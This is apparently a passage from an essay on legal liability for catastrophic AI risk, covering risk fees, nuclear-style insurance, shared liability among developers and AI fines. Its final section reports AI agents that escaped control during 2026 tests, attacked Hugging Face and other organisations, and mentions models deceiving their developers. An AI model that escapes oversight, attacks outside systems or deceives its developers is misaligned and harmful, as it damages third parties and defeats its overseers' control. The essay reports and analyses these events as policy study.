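Charging for the risk of a catastrophe requires an estimate of its probability. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would be practical, because a regulator can count tonnes of carbon dioxide but cannot easily measure how much one decision in an AI laboratory adds to the danger. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding honest answers with a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the other experts will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. People who sincerely hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so under certain assumptions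 the best strategy is to answer truthfully. The organisers do not need to know the right answer, which is essential when only a catastrophe could reveal it.

The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their answers could still all be wrong. If they put the risk at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee falls from $4.95 billion to about $0.5 billion and the $1 billion precaution no longer pays for itself. The developers taking part would also gain much more from a lower fee than from the survey's rewards, so they have a reason to agree on low answers in advance. A government that wants its own companies to beat foreign ones would be tempted to accept those answers.

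Trout would spend the fees on safety research and let developers contribute to projects to influence which ones receive public money. This would also help pay for precautions that nobody has invented yet.

### The nuclear pool

The American nuclear industry has combined compulsory insurance with shared liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor site has to buy $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16.3 billion. Beyond that the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do for the victims.

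An accident at one nuclear plant can therefore cost every other operator money. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The pool is probably only part of the reason they founded the institute, because operators also feared that regulators or the public would close the whole industry after another accident.

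In a second 2024 paper, Trout takes nuclear insurance as a model for AI. Developers would have limited but strict liability for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects the insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and even lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have.

Weil thinks the Price-Anderson model is wrong for AI. It may be reasonable to limit what a nuclear operator owes and otherwise rely on safety rules, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. Weil therefore wants developers and their insurers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes, which Price-Anderson puts on the public. The limit can be far too low even for nuclear power. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen,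 several times the American compensation pool.

### Making AI companies pay for each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal follows the American system of guaranty funds, in which insurance companies pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

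Each company's share would depend on its risk, measured by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman compares this to American deposit insurance, for which riskier banks pay more. But computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size. The imaginary company could spend $1 billion a year on safety without changing any of those figures, so its share would not fall.

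Suppose nine other companies, each worth $50 billion, belong to the scheme. The ten companies together could pay $500 billion, a tenth of the $5 trillion loss. The first company would still expect to lose only $50 million of its own money each year. Its nine rivals would each expect to lose another $50 million a year because of it, or $450 million in total. The scheme thus does almost nothing directly to the company taking the risk, and relies on the others to restrain it.

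Friedman expects them to try. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, or set up a mutual insurance fund that gives better cover to members with higher standards, as many large American law firms have. A company that pays to develop a safety tool now gets little of the benefit if everyone can copy it. Under the scheme, it would gain when its rivals copied the tool, because it would be less likely to pay for their disasters. But the rivals would need to inspect one another's secret work, and they might use their agreements to keep prices up or newcomers out. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law, which would make the safety agreements easier to reach but also remove a protection against abuse. A foreign developer could stay outside the scheme.

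Sharing the bill could also make companies more careless. The simplest protection is to spend everything the responsible company has before asking the others for money. But Friedman points out that bankruptcy might destroy a company whose safety research is valuable, or pass its technology to less scrupulous owners. A law could instead require the others to contribute only above a fixed sum, and treat their contributions as loans the responsible company must repay.

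The scheme also needs courts to find the first company liable. If victims rarely win, the other companies will rarely have to pay and will have little reason to watch one another.

### Contracts and regulation instead of lawsuits

Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, mainly to fill gaps until governments write proper safety rules. They worry that courts develop the law too slowly for AI and that strict liability could discourage useful innovation. For example, a developer captures only part of the benefit of a new medicine, so it may abandon a worthwhile project if it has to pay for all the harm.

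Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and that letting developers harm people for free is a badly targeted subsidy. Legislatures could also announce strict liability in advance instead of waiting for the courts. Regulators have to estimate the risk just as a jury does, but before any system has failed. Weil's best argument is that a rule can require only precautions that regulators already know about, while a company that must pay for any harm has a reason to look for new ones.

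That argument works well for harms that companies can afford. For the largest harms, it assumes that near misses are common enough for courts to charge for the risk through punitive damages. A rule can apply even without near misses, which is a considerable advantage if the worst systems fail without warning. Weil also accepts some regulation, for instance to protect advanced models from government hackers that a company couldn't keep out on its own.

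Other critics of tort law put more trust in contracts. A hospital that buys an AI system can ask for tests, a warranty and a promise that the developer will pay if patients sue. The buyer and the developer understand the product better than a jury would, and can agree on terms before anything goes wrong. Contracts can protect buyers well, but they protect third parties only if the buyer expects to be liable for harming them. They do nothing for a stranger harmed by a system that nobody has bought yet.

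In 2025, policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies overseen by the government certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI, so the public would give up some punishment after the fact in return for inspection beforehand. But certifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to be lenient, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees shows how badly delegated inspection can fail.

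### Fines for unsafe conduct

Some laws already penalise developers before anyone suffers harm. These are the largest fines:

| Law | What it penalises | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose AI | Breaking duties such as assessing and reducing serious risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Failing to publish or follow a safety plan, or to report certain incidents | $1 million per violation |
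| New York, due in January 2027 | Similar failures | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*), but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. A company with worldwide sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If avoiding the fine were its only reason to spend €1 billion a year on a precaution, the company would do so only if it thought the chance of receiving the maximum fine was above 83% in each year without the precaution.

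The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model in Europe, which a company with many European customers may fear more than the fine. This is the closest thing in AI law to the grounding of the 737 MAX, which cost Boeing far more than its fines did. But a developer could still cause a catastrophe with a system it uses only internally, which a restriction on sales would not stop.

The American state fines are trivial for a company deciding whether to spend $1 billion. California's law mainly makes developers disclose information. It requires the largest ones to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and fines them if they break their own plans, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising little. They must also report critical safety incidents, which should make some near misses harder to hide. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if somebody dies or is injured.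 However, a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe can count without an injury. These state laws may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 have provided an early test of the law. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Anthropic's Claude also attacked three outside organisations during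 tests. Such warnings are evidently not rare, which is encouraging for Weil's scheme. But California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators full details of the incidents, and companies might withhold details in this way if each incident could lead to a large award against them.

American authorities and campaigners responded within months. In August, Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. In September, a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a new state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

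California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The fines would come to $200,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

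The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers disagree about whether the act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies. By then, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, no court or regulator had announced a penalty against either company over the break-ins.
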